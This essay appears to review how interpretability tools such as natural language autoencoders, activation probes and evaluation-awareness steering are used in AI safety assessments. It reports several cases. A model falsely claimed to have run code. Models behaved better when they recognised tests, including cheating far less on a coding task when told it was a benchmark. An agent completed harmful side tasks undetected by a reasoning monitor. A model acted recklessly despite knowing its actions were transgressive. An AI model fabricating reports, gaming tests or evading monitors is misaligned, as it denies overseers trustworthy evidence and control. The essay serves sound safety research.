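The readings come from natural language autoencoders, a method introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description could contain invented details that barely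 affect the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. They also found that AI agents with access to the descriptions beat baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

For Mythos 5.1, an investigator built on Claude looked for places where the descriptions differed from the model's words or went beyond its visible behaviour. In one case, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version won "in my runs", although it had no tool for running code. The descriptions at those words indicated that the model "never actually ran it in the session". The list of tools was enough to show that the claim was false. The internal evidence also suggests that the model knew this, which would make the claim a fabrication rather than a mistake.

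In another case, the model behaved well but the internal reading looked unsafe. In a long simulated conversation with a user who had become heavily dependent on it, the model declined to make major decisions for the user and kept recommending friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly referred to the exchange as a graded exercise. The descriptions can't show whether the model behaved well because it expected a grade. If it did, the conversation is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real user. If it would have behaved the same way anyway, the reading matters little for safety.

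Anthropic lists other patterns, including harmful actions that the model seemed to have decided on before it began to reason about them, and unrequested actions that it internally represented as having the user's approval. Anthropic concludes that none of the patterns indicates a significant misalignment concern. The evidence for that conclusion is limited because the activations all came from an early snapshot of the model. Behavioural monitoring had also already flagged most of the transcripts, so the exercise provides little evidence about problems that don't show in behaviour. An investigator from the same model family could also share the model's misjudgements.

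Anthropic did not base its overall rating on internal evidence either. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Similarly, the interpretability findings for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 helped explain observed misconduct. Anthropic reports that the model sometimes acted recklessly in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internal states indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive.

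### Correcting for awareness of tests

Internal evidence has most clearly affected safety assessment when models recognise that they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. A developer relying on these outputs alone would have reported a misalignment rate of zero. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

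The result of the same intervention on Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may be more willing to assist misuse when it doesn't suspect a test, or suspicion of a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attacker. Measuring the awareness reading on misuse attempts from real traffic would help distinguish the two, since only the second explanation predicts a high reading there.

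Controls matter here too. In similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.8, suppressing one direction unrelated to evaluation awareness reduced the model's mentions of being tested about as much as suppressing the relevant directions did. A drop in such mentions may therefore result from disturbing the model in general.

For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic converted internal readings into scores from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that a judge model found a link between the reading and a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the audit transcripts reached this level for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a good objection, because readers can't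 tell from the 43% figure alone whether to adjust the safety results slightly or discard them.

A simple behavioural experiment, with no access to activations, can supply part of the answer. peralice added one line to a coding task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. The experiment covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but it suggests that tests that are obviously tests now make this model look better than it is.

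### Supplement, alarm or certificate

Those who think behavioural tests must be supplemented with internal evidence argue mainly that the alternatives are getting weaker. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from a long-term effort to understand whole networks toward work that could affect safety within 18 months. Monitors that read a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey's examples are Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning OpenAI found harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

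Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 support the same conclusion. In SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent is told to complete a harmful side task without arousing suspicion, the model succeeded undetected in 16% to 17% of attempts even when a monitoring model could read its reasoning, though it wrote very little.

This is a strong argument that developers need something beyond text, but not that activation monitors will meet the need. Lindsey calls for evaluating them as well as deploying them. How much an internal measure adds to a behavioural test depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each misses 20 of 100 unsafe models. If the errors are independent, about four models get past both, but if both miss the same 20, adding the internal measure catches no more unsafe models.

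Other developers use internal measures mainly as an alarm that takes little compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places activation probes at "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) promotes its probes as an efficient way to detect, in real time, agents that cheat on their tasks. This is the least demanding use of a probe, because a false alarm only leads to a second review. Misses are more serious if the reviewer sees only what the probe flags. If the probe catches 90% of incidents and the reviewer recognises 95% of those, together they catch 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, and improving the reviewer cannot raise the total above 90%. Developers could at least estimate how much the probe misses by sending the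 reviewer a random sample of unflagged cases.

The most sceptical position is that internal evidence is too weak to certify a model, at least against deception. A course outline from MAIA, an AI alignment group at MIT, summarises the view of Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind that interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one layer of defence among several. "Never" is hard to justify for a field whose methods change every few months, but the small number of models tested so far supports the sceptics for now. To claim with 95% confidence that a measure misses fewer than 1% of unsafe models, a developer would have to test it on at least 299 independent unsafe models without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Testing one model on thousands of prompts doesn't reduce this number, because the claim is about models. Messenger tested AMS on 14 models, and the study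 of dissociated models built three. Even a sample of 299 would support the claim only for the kinds of unsafe model it included, which would leave out a model that had learned to deceive its developers in a new way.
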